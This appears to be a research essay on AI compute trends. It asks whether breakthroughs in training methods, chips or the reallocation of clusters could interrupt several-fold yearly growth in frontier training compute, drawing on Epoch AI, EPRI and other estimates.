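If an LSTM reaches a given error with C FLOP of training compute, a Transformer reaches the same error with less. The ratio of the LSTM's compute to the Transformer's grows in proportion to C^0.28, because 1 − 0.067/0.093 ≈ 0.28. It almost doubles with each tenfold increase in C.

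Ho also cites a direct comparison from *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020), in which a Transformer used 61 times less compute to match a 2014 system at translating English into French.

| Source | Basis | Compute without the Transformer, FLOP | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho | statistical comparison of models | 10²² | 6.6x |
| Ho | statistical comparison of models | 10²⁵ | 7.2x |
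| Hernandez and Brown | one translation task | not given | 61x |
| Gundlach and colleagues | small experiments | about 10¹⁶ | 7.9x |
| Gundlach and colleagues | small experiments | about 10¹⁸ | 29x |
| Gundlach and colleagues | extrapolation | typical of 2017 | 77x |
| Gundlach and colleagues | extrapolation | 1.3 × 10²² (typical of 2023) | 352x |

The 352x figure is very rough because the extrapolation depends on a small difference between two exponents. If that difference were a quarter smaller or larger, the estimated total efficiency gain from 2012 to 2023 would change from 3,360x to about 500x or 36,000x. Gundlach and colleagues may also have compared a well-tuned Transformer with a poorly tuned LSTM, since researchers have spent years learning to scale Transformers and far less time on LSTMs. But they cite a study of speech models that also found that Transformers improve more steeply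 with scale, so the direction of the effect is better supported than its size.

### The argument in premises

The argument from the Transformer has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The Transformer was one of the largest gains in training efficiency that the field has seen.
2. Training compute kept growing several-fold a year afterwards.
3. A future breakthrough is unlikely to be larger.
4. So a future breakthrough is unlikely to interrupt the growth of training compute.

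All the estimates suggest that the Transformer was a large gain by the standards of the field. Gundlach and colleagues find that most other innovations improved efficiency by less than 1.5x, and they attribute 72 per cent of the gain up to 2023, on a logarithmic scale, to the Transformer alone. If the true figure is near 7x, though, the Transformer was a milder test of the efficiency argument than its reputation suggests, and the roughly tenfold gain from early reasoning models was just as large. If the figure is 352x, the gain was smaller in 2017 and grew as training runs did, so companies had years to adjust to it.

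The claim that nothing larger will come has much less support. One dominant breakthrough in a decade suggests that such events are rare, but it is little evidence of how large they can be. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026), by Forethought, a group that researches the effects of advanced AI, argues that some improvements become visible only once training runs reach a certain size. Past gains would then be weak evidence about future ones. A method discovered later could also bring a larger gain, because developers would apply it to bigger runs.

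Human learning also suggests that there may be room for large gains. A child hears perhaps 100 million words by the early teens, whereas the largest disclosed training datasets hold around 40 trillion tokens, some 400,000 times as many. This comparison overstates the gap, since children also learn from sight and touch and inherit a brain shaped by evolution. Still, it would be hard to argue that the Transformer came close to the limit of training efficiency.

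The size of a breakthrough may matter less than how developers respond to it. If the elasticity of demand is above 1, even a breakthrough ten times as large as the Transformer would speed up the trend. The conclusion depends on the unstated assumption that developers would respond to the next breakthrough as they did to the Transformer.

### The change of slope around 2018

Growth in compute at the frontier slowed at about the time the Transformer arrived, and this is the hardest fact to reconcile with the argument. EPRI gives growth of 6.7x a year before 2018 and 4.2x a year since. After five years at the lower rate, the biggest models had about a tenth of the compute that the earlier trend would have given them. Epoch AI's best estimate for the date of the change is January 2018, seven months after the Transformer paper. These figures are consistent with developers using part of the efficiency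 gain to save compute.

*"AI and Compute" trend isn't predictive of what is happening* (Lyzhov, 2021) describes an even sharper break. The compute of the largest run doubled about ten times between 2015 and 2018 but less than once in the following three years. The second count starts from AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's 2017 Go-playing system, which was far larger than anything else at the time. GPT-3, in 2020, used only about 1.5 times as much compute. From AlphaGo Zero to Grok 4, the record grew about 2.7x a year, which barely counts as several-fold growth.

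Epoch AI's preferred estimate leaves out AlphaGo Zero and its predecessor AlphaGo Master. An appendix shows what happens to the result when they are included, and when the fitted line is allowed to jump as well as bend.

| Systems included | Shape of the fitted trend | Growth after the change (interval) | Date of the change (interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without AlphaGo | one growth rate throughout | 5.3x (4.9x to 5.7x) | none |
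| Without AlphaGo | change of slope | 4.2x (3.6x to 4.9x) | January 2018 (October 2016 to August 2019) |
| Without AlphaGo | change of slope and a jump | 4.8x (3.8x to 6.0x) | August 2018 (September 2014 to June 2020) |
| With AlphaGo | change of slope | 3.3x (2.8x to 4.1x) | January 2018 (December 2016 to January 2018) |
| With AlphaGo | change of slope and a jump | 4.4x (3.7x to 5.3x) | June 2018 (December 2016 to April 2019) |

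Including the two AlphaGo systems makes the slowdown look sharper, but even without them, a trend with a change of slope fits better than a single growth rate in essentially all of Epoch AI's 1,000 random resamplings. The treatment of outliers therefore explains part of the disagreement about how much growth fell, but probably doesn't explain why a fall appears in the data at all.

The date of the slowdown is less certain than the slowdown itself. In *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) separated unusually large models from the rest and found that they formed a separate trend from late 2015. Training compute for these models doubled every 9.9 months, or grew about 2.3x a year, while compute for ordinary models kept growing 4.3x a year. A slowdown that began in 2015 could not have been a response to the Transformer. But Sevilla and colleagues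 warn that the slower rate might be noise, since it is based on 16 models, and they found no change around September 2015 among models that set a new record for compute.

### What could have caused the slowdown

Epoch AI's suggested explanation is the end of a "compute overhang". In the early 2010s, researchers used only a small part of the compute they could have obtained, so they could scale up quickly with small clusters of graphics chips. Beyond about 10²² FLOP, they needed large dedicated clusters and better hardware. On P100s, the Nvidia chips used for the original Transformer, a run of that size would have needed about 1,000 chips running for a month at 40 per cent utilisation. Once the spare capacity was gone, compute could grow only as fast as developers bought more chips, obtained better ones or trained for longer. Epoch AI says it is not confident in this account.

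Sevilla and colleagues describe a 2022 analysis by Lohn and Musser, who concluded that, because of cost, hardware shortages and engineering difficulty, growth in training compute could not continue at its mid-2010s pace and might already have slowed. They extrapolated a doubling time of 3.4 months, or 11.5x a year, which almost no budget could have supported for long.

These explanations largely overlap, because costs start to matter when spare compute runs out. Both predict that compute growth will slow when training runs reach a certain size, whatever the kind of model. If developers had instead used the Transformer to save compute, growth should have slowed first for language models, since they were the first to adopt it.

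Instead, the compute used to train notable language models grew 9.5x a year between June 2017 and May 2024, about twice as fast as for notable models in general. Growth among the largest language models fell to about 5x a year only around mid-2020, when they caught up with the largest models of any kind. EPRI also dates the dominance of language models to about 2020. In 2018 most frontier models still did other things, such as playing games or recognising images, so the Transformer seems unlikely to have slowed the growth of compute at the frontier.

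This order of events makes the end of the overhang a more likely cause than the Transformer, but the evidence is inconclusive. Epoch AI has only 21 compute estimates for notable language models from before June 2017, too few to compare growth before and after the Transformer. The change among language models could have happened any time from April 2019 to December 2021, a range that overlaps slightly with the one for all frontier models. The data also cannot show how compute would have grown without the Transformer. Growth might have fallen below 4.2x, because developers would have struggled to spread recurrent networks over thousands of chips.

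The largest training runs did keep growing several-fold a year, as the argument assumes, but more slowly than before. The slowdown probably had little to do with the Transformer.

### Convolutional networks and mixture-of-experts models

Two other advances in model design provide some further evidence. Convolutional networks scan an image with the same small filters at every position, which also makes them easy to run in parallel. They led the rise of deep learning in the early 2010s, after one of them, AlexNet, won an image-recognition contest in 2012. Sevilla and colleagues find that training compute doubled every 21 months until about 2010 and every 6 months after that, so its growth rate rose from about 1.5x to 4.3x a year.

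Efficiency improved quickly in the same period. According to Hernandez and Brown's figures, as Ho reports them, researchers could match AlexNet in 2019 with 44 times less compute than in 2012, an improvement of about 1.7x a year. Researchers still trained ever larger models, so efficiency and compute clearly rose together. The network design does not deserve all the credit, because convolutional networks had existed since the 1980s and became practical on a large scale only when researchers had fast graphics chips and large collections of labelled images.

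For mixture-of-experts models, Gundlach and colleagues assume a compute-equivalent gain of 2x. Forethought considers this too low and cites two studies, which estimate gains of 7x at 10²² FLOP and 20x at 10²⁰ FLOP and both find that the gain grows with scale. Developers adopted the design widely in the 2020s, and the compute used in the largest known training runs stayed on trend at least until Grok 4. This case adds little independent evidence, however, because developers introduced the design gradually and applied it to Transformers during the same years of rapidly growing investment.

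This short list also reflects a selection effect. Developers with growing clusters adopt the methods that work best on growing clusters, and those become the famous breakthroughs. Methods that mainly help small models get less attention. Forethought gives the example of filtering training data, which one study found useful for small runs but harmful with enough compute. History therefore contains few examples of methods that would make large clusters less useful. The same selection will probably apply to the next breakthrough, at least as long as the largest developers decide what to adopt.

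### How far the case carries over

The historical record by itself, with one case or even three, can support only a loose estimate. Laplace's rule of succession is a simple formula for cases where nothing else is known. If an event has happened s times in n trials, the chance that it happens next time is (s + 1)/(n + 2). If the Transformer is the only trial and it did not interrupt the trend, the chance that the next breakthrough would do so is one in three. If convolutional networks and mixture-of-experts models are added as trials that also did not interrupt it, the chance is one in five. These are not serious forecasts, because the formula leaves out everything known about developers' incentives.

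The Transformer was also adopted more slowly than a similar advance might be today. Almost three years passed between the Transformer paper and GPT-3, the first Transformer to set a clear record for training compute. Even a gain of 77x, spread evenly over three years, is about 4.3x a year. Developers now watch one another's work closely and could adopt a published method within months. Such a sudden gain would be a harsher test of the efficiency argument, although its effect on training runs might take time to appear. Developers have already committed to years of chip deliveries, so they would probably use the new method on clusters they had already planned and make any cuts in later orders.

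Training budgets were tiny in 2017. The Transformer in *Attention Is All You Need* reached record translation quality after as little as twelve hours on eight P100s. That is 96 chip-hours, or at most 3.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP if each chip performs about 10¹³ operations per second. AlphaGo Zero used more than 50,000 times as much compute. A company could multiply the cost of such experiments many times over without its investors noticing, so it had little reason to treat a more efficient method as a way to save money.

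By late 2026 OpenAI was spending tens of billions of dollars a year more than it took in, and a large efficiency gain could reduce those losses. But developers can now sell a better model immediately, whereas in 2017 they had almost no revenue from language models. This gives them a stronger reason to keep their compute and use it to improve the product. Because budgets were small in 2017, the Transformer is a poor guide to how companies behave when money is tight, but the small budgets do not show that companies would now choose to save.

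The most serious difference could be the kind of breakthrough. According to the curves that Gundlach and colleagues fitted, halving an LSTM's removable error would take about 31,000 times as much compute (2^(1/0.067)), compared with about 1,700 times for a Transformer. The new design increased the benefit of scaling up, and developers took advantage of this early on. Ho attributes about 79 per cent of the improvement from a 2016 LSTM to a 2018 Transformer to the model's larger size, and only about 21 per cent to greater efficiency.

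A method that needed far less training data might have a different effect. The compute of a run is roughly 6 × parameters × tokens, so training a model of the same size on a hundredth of the data would take a hundredth of the compute. That alone would not end the demand for large clusters, because existing datasets would go a hundred times further, which could make much larger models worth training.

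Demand would weaken if the method also gained less from additional compute. Suppose it started with a much lower error than a Transformer but had an exponent of 0.05 instead of 0.093. Halving the remaining error would then take about a million times as much compute, compared with about 1,700 times for a Transformer. A developer using this method could have little reason to order a larger cluster, even if its model were the best in the world.

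## Hardware: how a breakthrough in chips could speed scaling up or interrupt it

A better chip lowers the price of each operation, whereas a more efficient training method reduces the number of operations needed to train the same model. Buyers usually respond to a lower price by buying more. In the demand model used above for training efficiency, a tenfold fall in the price of compute raises training compute 3.2x if the elasticity is 0.5 and tenfold if it is 1. Spending falls by about two-thirds in the first case, but compute rises at any elasticity above zero.

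If a breakthrough in chips slowed scaling, it would therefore have to do so in some other way. Buyers might stop ordering while they waited for the new chip. Old clusters might lose so much value that lenders refused to finance new ones. Factories and software might take years to convert. The new device might also not perform countable operations, in which case measured growth would stop even though developers kept scaling.

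### How fast chips already improve

Chips already improve quickly without a breakthrough. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), Nvidia's H100 cost six times as much at its 2022 release as the P100 did in 2016, but performed 17 times as much computation per dollar. The table gives the main trends.

| Measure | Improvement per year | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of a chip, without special circuits for AI or shorter number formats | about 1.2x | Epoch AI |
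| Speed of a chip on AI work, since 2015 | about 1.6x | Epoch AI |
| Price-performance across chip generations, since the early 2010s | about 1.3x | Epoch AI |
| Price-performance of the chips sold, 2023–2025 | 1.49x (1.36x to 1.66x) | Epoch AI |
| Energy efficiency of about 47 chips, 2010–2023 | 1.26x | EPRI |
| Energy efficiency of leading AI supercomputers, 2019–2025 | 1.34x | Pilz and colleagues |
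| Energy efficiency of nine widely used AI chips, since 2019 | 1.40x | EPRI |

The 1.49x is an average, and progress has been very uneven. Epoch AI finds that the price-performance of the chips sold rose only 6 per cent a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Blackwell, Nvidia's next generation of chips.

Energy efficiency improves by 26 to 40 per cent a year, depending on which chips the sample includes. Gains in the newest chips vary too widely to settle the rate. By EPRI's calculation, Nvidia's B200 is 62 per cent more efficient than the H100, a gain of 27 per cent a year, while Google's sixth-generation TPU gained 67 per cent on its predecessor in just over a year. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI tripled its data-centre power in both 2024 and 2025 while its computing power grew about 4x a year. The difference implies that better chips added about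 33 per cent a year, near the middle of the range.

Where power is scarce, a chip's energy efficiency matters more than its price. Epoch AI considered a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP possible by 2030, needing about 6 gigawatts, assuming chips became four times as efficient. If they became ten times as efficient, the same run would need 2.4 gigawatts. EPRI points out that developers might use such a gain to train larger models rather than reduce their power demand.

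### Waiting for a better chip

Consider a developer that wants a model finished in T months and knows that a chip with m times the price-performance will arrive in w months. If it buys chips and starts now, it gets T months of computing. If it waits, it gets m × (T − w). Waiting gives more compute only if

w < T × (1 − 1/m)

For a model due in eight months, waiting up to four months for a chip twice as good is better than starting on the old chips. For a chip ten times as good, the limit is about seven months.

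The change from Nvidia's H100 and H200 to Blackwell shows how buyers behave. Nvidia announced Blackwell in March 2024, and it offered about 1.9 times as much performance per dollar. The first sizeable sales came in the fourth quarter, roughly eight months later. By the rule above, only a developer whose model was due more than 17 months after the announcement should have waited. The figures below are totals for Blackwell and for all chips, based on Epoch AI's estimates of chip sales.

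| Quarter | H100 and H200, $ billion | Blackwell, $ billion | All AI chips covered, $ billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 Q1 | 16.1 | 0 | 22.4 |
| 2024 Q2 | 18.9 | 0 | 26.9 |
| 2024 Q3 | 23.0 | 0 | 32.4 |
| 2024 Q4 | 19.6 | 7.7 | 38.5 |
| 2025 Q1 | 8.7 | 19.8 | 42.0 |
| 2025 Q2 | 6.0 | 25.9 | 42.9 |
| 2025 Q3 | 3.3 | 36.4 | 50.9 |
| 2025 Q4 | 0.6 | 47.5 | 60.1 |

Buyers spent 42 per cent more on the old chips in the third quarter of 2024 than in the first, although they knew that much better ones were coming. Total spending rose every quarter. It grew most slowly in the second quarter of 2025, by 2 per cent, partly because the United States restricted sales of the H20, a chip that Nvidia made for China. Computing power grew faster than spending, and the chips sold in the last quarter of 2025 had about four times the combined performance of those sold in the third quarter of 2024.

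There may have been a lull before Rubin, the generation after Blackwell. Epoch AI sees some evidence that growth in new computing capacity slowed further after 2024. The evidence is not statistically significant, though, and Nvidia had recorded no Rubin sales by the end of its July quarter. The unsold servers and falling rents of late 2026 could reflect either weak demand or buyers waiting for Rubin.

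Buyers might well wait if they expected the next generation of chips to improve price-performance tenfold rather than twofold, but training compute would jump once they bought the new chips. If developers bought nothing for two years and then spent a normal budget on chips ten times as good as the old ones, their new clusters would be about five times as fast as the trend implies, because ordinary progress would have improved chips only twofold by then. Training compute would fall far behind the trend for two years and then end up more than a year ahead of it. This assumes that developers still have the money and that factories can fill the orders.

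### The longest useful training run

Steady progress also gives developers a reason to wait, and this limits how long a single run should last. Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, consider a developer that has to finish a model by a date T and chooses a starting date S. It fixes its hardware and methods at the start. If these improve at a combined continuous rate g, the run delivers

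effective compute = c × e^(gS) × (T − S)

where c is a constant. Starting slightly later raises the middle factor at a rate of g a year. It also shortens the time left, and the proportional loss is 1/(T − S) a year. As long as the run is longer than 1/g, the gain is larger than the loss and the developer should start later. The run that achieves the most by the deadline therefore lasts exactly 1/g.

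The rate g is the sum of the natural logarithms of the yearly improvements. With chips improving 1.4x a year and training methods 3x,

g = ln 1.4 + ln 3 ≈ 0.34 + 1.10 = 1.44

and 1/g is 0.70 years, or about eight months. If the developer's budget also grows 2.4x a year, waiting brings in more money too. That adds ln 2.4 ≈ 0.88 to g, and the longest useful run falls to about five months.

A training run moderately longer or shorter than the optimum delivers only a little less. With g at 1.44, a run of 17 months delivers 28 per cent less than an eight-month run that ends on the same day, and a run of four months delivers 19 per cent less. A developer that values an early release can easily justify the short run.

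The result depends much more on training methods than on chips, and estimates of progress in methods vary widely. The table applies the formula to several combinations.

| What improves each year | Longest useful run |
|---|---|
| Chips 1.4x | 36 months |
| Chips 1.4x, methods 1.57x (Patel and Han's estimate) | 15 months |
| Chips 1.4x, methods 3x | 8 months |
| Chips 2x, methods 3x | 7 months |
| Chips 1.4x, methods 3x, budget 2.4x, with new chips joining during the run | 7 months |
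| Chips 1.4x, methods 3x, budget 2.4x, with no new chips during the run | 5 months |

The row in which new chips join during the run uses an extended formula that Sevilla and colleagues added in May 2026. A developer that can add chips later has less reason to wait for its budget to grow. In 2022, they calculated a limit of 14 to 15 months because they used older estimates, which showed slower progress in methods.

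If the computing speed that a dollar buys permanently grew 2x a year instead of 1.4x, the longest useful training run would become about a fifth shorter. This reduction would happen only once, whereas computing speed per dollar would gain a further 43 per cent on the slower trend every year. On this argument, faster progress in hardware still speeds up scaling.

But developers don't seem to plan their runs this way. *Empirical Evidence Against "The Longest Training Run"*, a LessWrong post from a 2023 mentoring programme with Epoch AI's researchers, examined 95 training runs. The runs used chips that were on average 2.5 years old and gave about half the computing speed per dollar of the best hardware available. For runs above 10²⁰ FLOP, the average age was three years. The theory predicts a trade-off between the length of a run and the quality of its hardware, but the data showed none in most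 years.

The post gives two reasons. New chips arrive every year or two, so delaying a three-month run by a few weeks usually brings no better hardware. Chips also keep most of their value after a run, whereas the theory counts their full price as a cost of training one model. The post still describes the upper limits as plausible, because the longest run in its data lasted six months. In a reply, an Epoch AI researcher defended the limit of about a year but agreed that developers mainly weigh further improvement of the model against the drawbacks of releasing it late.

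### What happens when runs stop getting longer

The limit matters for the trend because a good part of the growth in compute has come from longer runs. Epoch AI analysed 38 frontier language models and found that training time had grown 1.4x a year since 2020 (90 per cent interval 1.3x to 1.5x). It puts the longest useful run at 8.6 months (interval 6.1 to 14.2 months). If runs keep lengthening, they will reach this limit around May 2027 (interval August 2025 to September 2029).

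Most frontier runs are still well below the limit. According to EPRI, OpenAI reportedly trained GPT-4 for 90 to 100 days, and xAI may have trained Grok 3 for about 120. Falcon-180B's 180-day run was the longest disclosed among recent large models.

If run lengths stopped growing and nothing else changed, growth in training compute would fall from 4.2x to about 3.0x a year (4.2 / 1.4). The fall would be larger, to 2.6x a year, if longer runs supplied a third of the growth since 2018, as Epoch AI estimates. In a 2025 podcast, Sevilla and Edelman of Epoch AI discussed a similar change, from 5x to between 2.5x and 3x. Edelman considered three to six months a reasonable length for a run, because a model needs a lot of work after pretraining to become a product. She also thought growth had probably already dropped below 5x.

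Developers could make up the difference by using more chips at once. Sevilla and Edelman thought Grok 3 used about 80,000 chips in a cluster of 100,000 to 200,000. Edelman thought that using whole clusters could keep growth at 5x for at least a couple of years, but she did not expect developers to go that far. If they don't, growth could plausibly slow for a lasting period in the late 2020s, even without a breakthrough in chips. Cheaper chips would help offset the slowdown.

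### Old clusters and their lenders

A breakthrough would reduce the value of every cluster already in operation. A company might, for example, borrow $7 billion to buy a $10 billion cluster. After two years of ordinary progress, the same computing speed would cost about $5 billion. If a chip with ten times the performance per dollar of the company's arrived in that time, the same computing speed would cost $1 billion, and the cluster would be worth far less than the lender had reason to expect.

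Chips normally remain competitive for longer than two years. For leading chips since Nvidia's V100, Epoch AI found a median of 3.9 years between a chip's release and the publication of the last frontier model trained on it, with a range of 2.3 to 4.5 years. The hardware's physical lifespan is less clear, and Epoch AI's *AI chip sales* calls the exact figures "a matter of controversy".

Owners would probably keep their old chips running. An H100 and its share of cooling and other equipment draw about 1,700 watts, which costs roughly 14 cents an hour at an assumed price of 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. If a tenfold improvement in chips cut the H100's rent from $2 an hour to 20 cents, the rent would still cover the electricity and leave about 6 cents an hour for other costs.

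A chip breakthrough could interrupt scaling because lenders who lost money on old clusters might stop funding new ones. But new clusters would also need much less money. On the past trend, cluster spending grows 2.4x a year and price-performance 1.4x, so the computing speed of the largest clusters grows about 3.4x. If new chips delivered ten times the performance per dollar, spending could fall by two-thirds in a year and computing speed would still grow about 3.4x.

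Only a very severe loss of borrowing would cause a larger fall in spending. Bonds issued by the five largest borrowers in the first nine months of 2026 equalled about two-fifths of the capex of the four biggest cloud companies. Losing all of that borrowing would cut the four cloud companies' spending by less than the two-thirds that a tenfold gain would offset. Smaller cloud companies that rely on debt would suffer far more, and so would the developers who rent from them. A gain of only twofold or threefold would offset a much smaller fall in spending. The outcome depends on whether new chips are available in quantity by the time funding runs short.

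### Converting factories and software

How quickly the industry could switch depends on the kind of breakthrough. A new design spreads quickly if existing factories can make it. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, rose from 20 per cent of spending on AI chips in the last quarter of 2024 to 79 per cent a year later. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* reports that one Blackwell model, the B300, came to provide most of the AI computing capacity Nvidia sold.

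Google's TPUs, chips designed specifically for AI, went through a similar change in 2026. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that Broadcom, which supplies them, shipped about 65 per cent more TPUs in the third quarter than in the second. The total computing power of those shipments doubled, because the newer chips were also more powerful.

However, a cheaper chip does not necessarily replace the others. Epoch AI estimates that one version of Google's TPU offered 2.5 times as much performance per dollar as Nvidia's best Blackwell chip in late 2025, yet buyers spent about 20 times as much in total on the Nvidia chip. The comparison favors Google because it uses what Google pays its manufacturing partners rather than a market price, and outside customers could only rent TPUs at the time. Epoch AI also warns that real performance depends heavily on how well software supports a chip, so a chip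 with a new kind of circuit could run below its advertised speed for years.

New materials would take longer than new designs. A 2023 article in Asterisk magazine describes a Chinese team's transistor made of graphene and molybdenum disulfide, with a claimed size of 0.34 nanometres. But a chip needs billions of transistors, and not every material suits mass production. Even a conventional leading-edge factory takes four to five years from the decision to invest.

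EPRI adds that developers might need time before they could use a sudden tenfold increase in computing power. A larger run needs a larger model and more data, and developers usually test their methods at intermediate sizes first.

None of these delays would reduce compute growth below its old rate as long as chipmakers kept producing the old chips during the change. But growth could slow if they converted their production lines too early and the new device then disappointed. TSMC makes almost all leading AI chips, so a mistake there would affect nearly every developer.

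### When operations stop being a good measure

Counting operations already distorts measures of hardware progress, because the count rises when developers switch to shorter numbers. A chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations per second on 16-bit numbers can perform about 2 × 10¹⁵ on 8-bit numbers. Epoch AI avoids this in its price-performance data by multiplying the number of operations by the number of bits in each number, which gives about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ in both cases.

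The move to lower-precision arithmetic has made measured compute grow faster. DeepSeek trained V3 partly in 8-bit arithmetic, and Nvidia has also trained a model in that format. Moving from 16-bit to 4-bit arithmetic could raise measured compute fourfold at most, equal to about one year of growth on the 4.2x-per-year trend. EPRI doubts that developers get the full benefit of each step, since less precise numbers can harm training and chips may spend more time idle.

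FLOP/s can also understate hardware progress, because it ignores a chip's memory and its links to other chips, both of which affect how much useful work the chip does. In November 2026 Epoch AI's *AI chips* introduced an index of inference performance that takes them into account. Capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6x while compute grew 2.6x, which suggests how much a count of operations can miss.

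Some new devices would make training operations much harder to count. Analogue circuits multiply by passing a current through a resistance, and random noise makes the result less exact than a digital multiplication. Neuromorphic chips, which imitate nerve cells, calculate only when a signal arrives, so the number of operations depends on the data. If developers moved to such machines, a graph of training compute could go flat while models improved as fast as before. Laws that apply above a certain amount of training compute would then not cover some of the strongest models. Researchers could estimate how many conventional operations it would take to train an equally good model, but that requires comparisons few developers would publish.

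### Optical, analogue, neuromorphic and superconducting chips

Asterisk estimated in 2023 that replacing transistors might make computing 5 to 1,000 times as fast, but that the replacement might not happen at all. No developer has publicly reported training a large model on any of the four main candidates to replace them. In late 2026 the leading AI chips were still Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium, which are all digital.

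Optical chips calculate with light, which produces less heat than electric current. Experimental optical switches have run at least a thousand times faster than transistors. But optical components are larger, because the channels that carry light must be hundreds of nanometres wide, while transistors have features of tens of nanometres. In 2025 engineers at Lightmatter, a maker of optical chips, reported in *Nature* that their processor could run existing image and language models, including BERT, with nearly the accuracy of ordinary electronics. This is the most advanced result for the technology, but it concerns inference with fairly small models, and the company has a commercial interest in it.

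Analogue in-memory computing stores a model's parameters as electrical resistances and does the arithmetic in the same place. This avoids moving data between memory and processor, which takes up much of the time and energy in ordinary chips. One possible component is the memristor, whose resistance depends on the charge that has already passed through it. IBM researchers built a chip with 35 million analogue memory cells and used it for speech recognition in 2023, after training the network on conventional hardware. Training is harder than inference for these circuits because it changes every parameter many times by very small amounts, and noise can be larger than the changes.

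Neuromorphic chips save energy when few of their artificial neurons are active. In 2025 researchers adapted a language model with 370 million parameters to run on Intel's neuromorphic chip Loihi 2. GPT-3, released in 2020, had almost 500 times as many parameters. The researchers used a model that had been trained on ordinary chips, so their work was about inference rather than training.

Superconducting circuits seem the furthest from being able to train a large model. They have almost no electrical resistance and switch very fast, but the usual designs work only at about four degrees above absolute zero, and they lack a dense, fast memory that works at that temperature. The largest have contained on the order of a million switches, while one Nvidia Blackwell chip has about 200 billion transistors.

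A breakthrough in any of these technologies in 2027 would be unlikely to be used for the largest training runs before the early 2030s. Laboratory progress can be surprisingly quick, but building factories and writing software would take years. A breakthrough might affect inference sooner, because all the existing demonstrations are of inference.

### If chips stop improving

Ordinary progress in chips could instead run out. Shorter number formats and specialized AI circuits explain a good part of recent gains, and Epoch AI thinks developers have already made most of the easy gains from lower precision. Without those two sources, chip speed has historically grown only about 1.2x a year.

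Transistors contribute less to scaling than they used to. According to Asterisk, the cost of a transistor stopped falling in 2011. Paolo Gargini, who chairs the semiconductor industry's forecasting group, expected the standard method of printing circuits to reach its limits around 2029. Random thermal motion may set another limit at about the same time, because it can switch a very small transistor on or off.

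Chips have nevertheless improved a great deal since 2011, so compute may keep getting cheaper even if transistors do not. Manufacturers can stack circuits in layers, and Asterisk expected stacking and better packaging to increase transistor density at least tenfold by 2030. EPRI thinks the physical limits on energy efficiency are more than a decade away.

An earlier warning about hardware limits proved far too pessimistic. Asterisk noted that chip speed had risen 90,000-fold in 20 years, while the speed of ordinary memory had risen only 30-fold. It calculated that if this continued and developers let the time spent moving data no more than double, training compute could grow at most threefold by 2030 and 17-fold by 2040. It suggested that GPT-5 might not arrive until 2040. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and by then Grok 4 had used about 25 times as much compute as GPT-4. Developers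 had bought faster memory and many more chips, each with its own memory.

If price-performance stopped improving while spending and run length kept growing at their past rates, growth in training compute would fall from 4.2x to 3.0x a year. The effect would be worse if other sources of growth were weak. If spending grew 1.77x a year, as in the capex plans for 2026, and run lengths stayed constant, compute would grow 1.77x a year instead of 2.5x. If spending were flat too, a developer could enlarge its biggest run only by taking chips from other work.

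## Repurposing: clusters moved from large training runs to inference, experiments and smaller runs

A developer's largest training run can stop growing even while the developer keeps adding chips. Suppose a developer has one million chips and uses 200,000 of them for its largest run. A year later it has 2.5 million but still uses 200,000 for its largest run. The run's share of the chips has fallen from 20 to 8 per cent, while the number available for inference, experiments and smaller runs has almost tripled, from 800,000 to 2.3 million.

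A single fall in the share of compute used for large training runs only delays growth. If the share halves, later runs are about six months behind the trend of 4.2x a year, but they can keep growing at that rate. Growth slows if the share keeps shrinking. It also slows if the share stays constant at a company whose total compute grows less than 4.2x a year, unless runs get longer.

### Where developers' compute goes

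The most detailed public figures on how an AI company divides its compute spending are for OpenAI in 2024. Epoch AI estimates that the company spent about $6.8 billion on compute that year, $5 billion of it on research and development (R&D) and $1.8 billion on inference. The final training runs of the models it released cost only about $500 million. The rest of the R&D money went to experiments, model-generated training data and unreleased models.

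These figures come from documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, so the last quarter is a projection. The documents listed $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research compute, and spread the cost of research compute over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years, which makes $2 billion of research compute in 2024. It estimated the cost of GPT-4.5 separately, assuming that the run used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The middle of those ranges gives roughly $390 million, which is most of the money spent on final runs.

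The estimate leaves out what Microsoft spent on running OpenAI's models in its own products. If Microsoft spent as much on this as OpenAI spent on inference, which is probably an overestimate, inference's share of the total would rise from 26 to 42 per cent.

Two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their R&D compute when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compared those disclosures with the estimated cost of each company's released models.

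| Developer | Period | R&D compute | Share spent on final training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai | mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |

Companies behind the frontier might need fewer experiments because they can learn from the leaders what works, but only MiniMax fits this pattern, and Z.ai doesn't. MiniMax's figure also depends heavily on one video model, whose training could have cost anything from $5 million to $51 million. Without that model's family, final runs' share of MiniMax's spending drops to about 12 per cent. Chips tend to sit idle more during experiments than during a final run, so final runs probably account for a larger share of computing operations than of spending.

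By 2025 the share of OpenAI's compute used for R&D had fallen from nearly three-quarters to about half, with inference using the rest, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Spending on R&D compute still rose, from $5 billion to $9 billion, by Epoch AI's estimate from press reports. OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, but there is no public breakdown of that figure.

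At some companies, inference used more power than training even before ChatGPT. EPRI cites a 2022 paper by Google researchers, which found that inference had used 60 per cent of the company's machine-learning energy over the previous three years. A Facebook paper from the same year put inference at 70 per cent of AI power capacity, training at 20 per cent and experiments at 10 per cent. Facebook was not yet training very large language models, so its figures are a poor guide to a company such as OpenAI.

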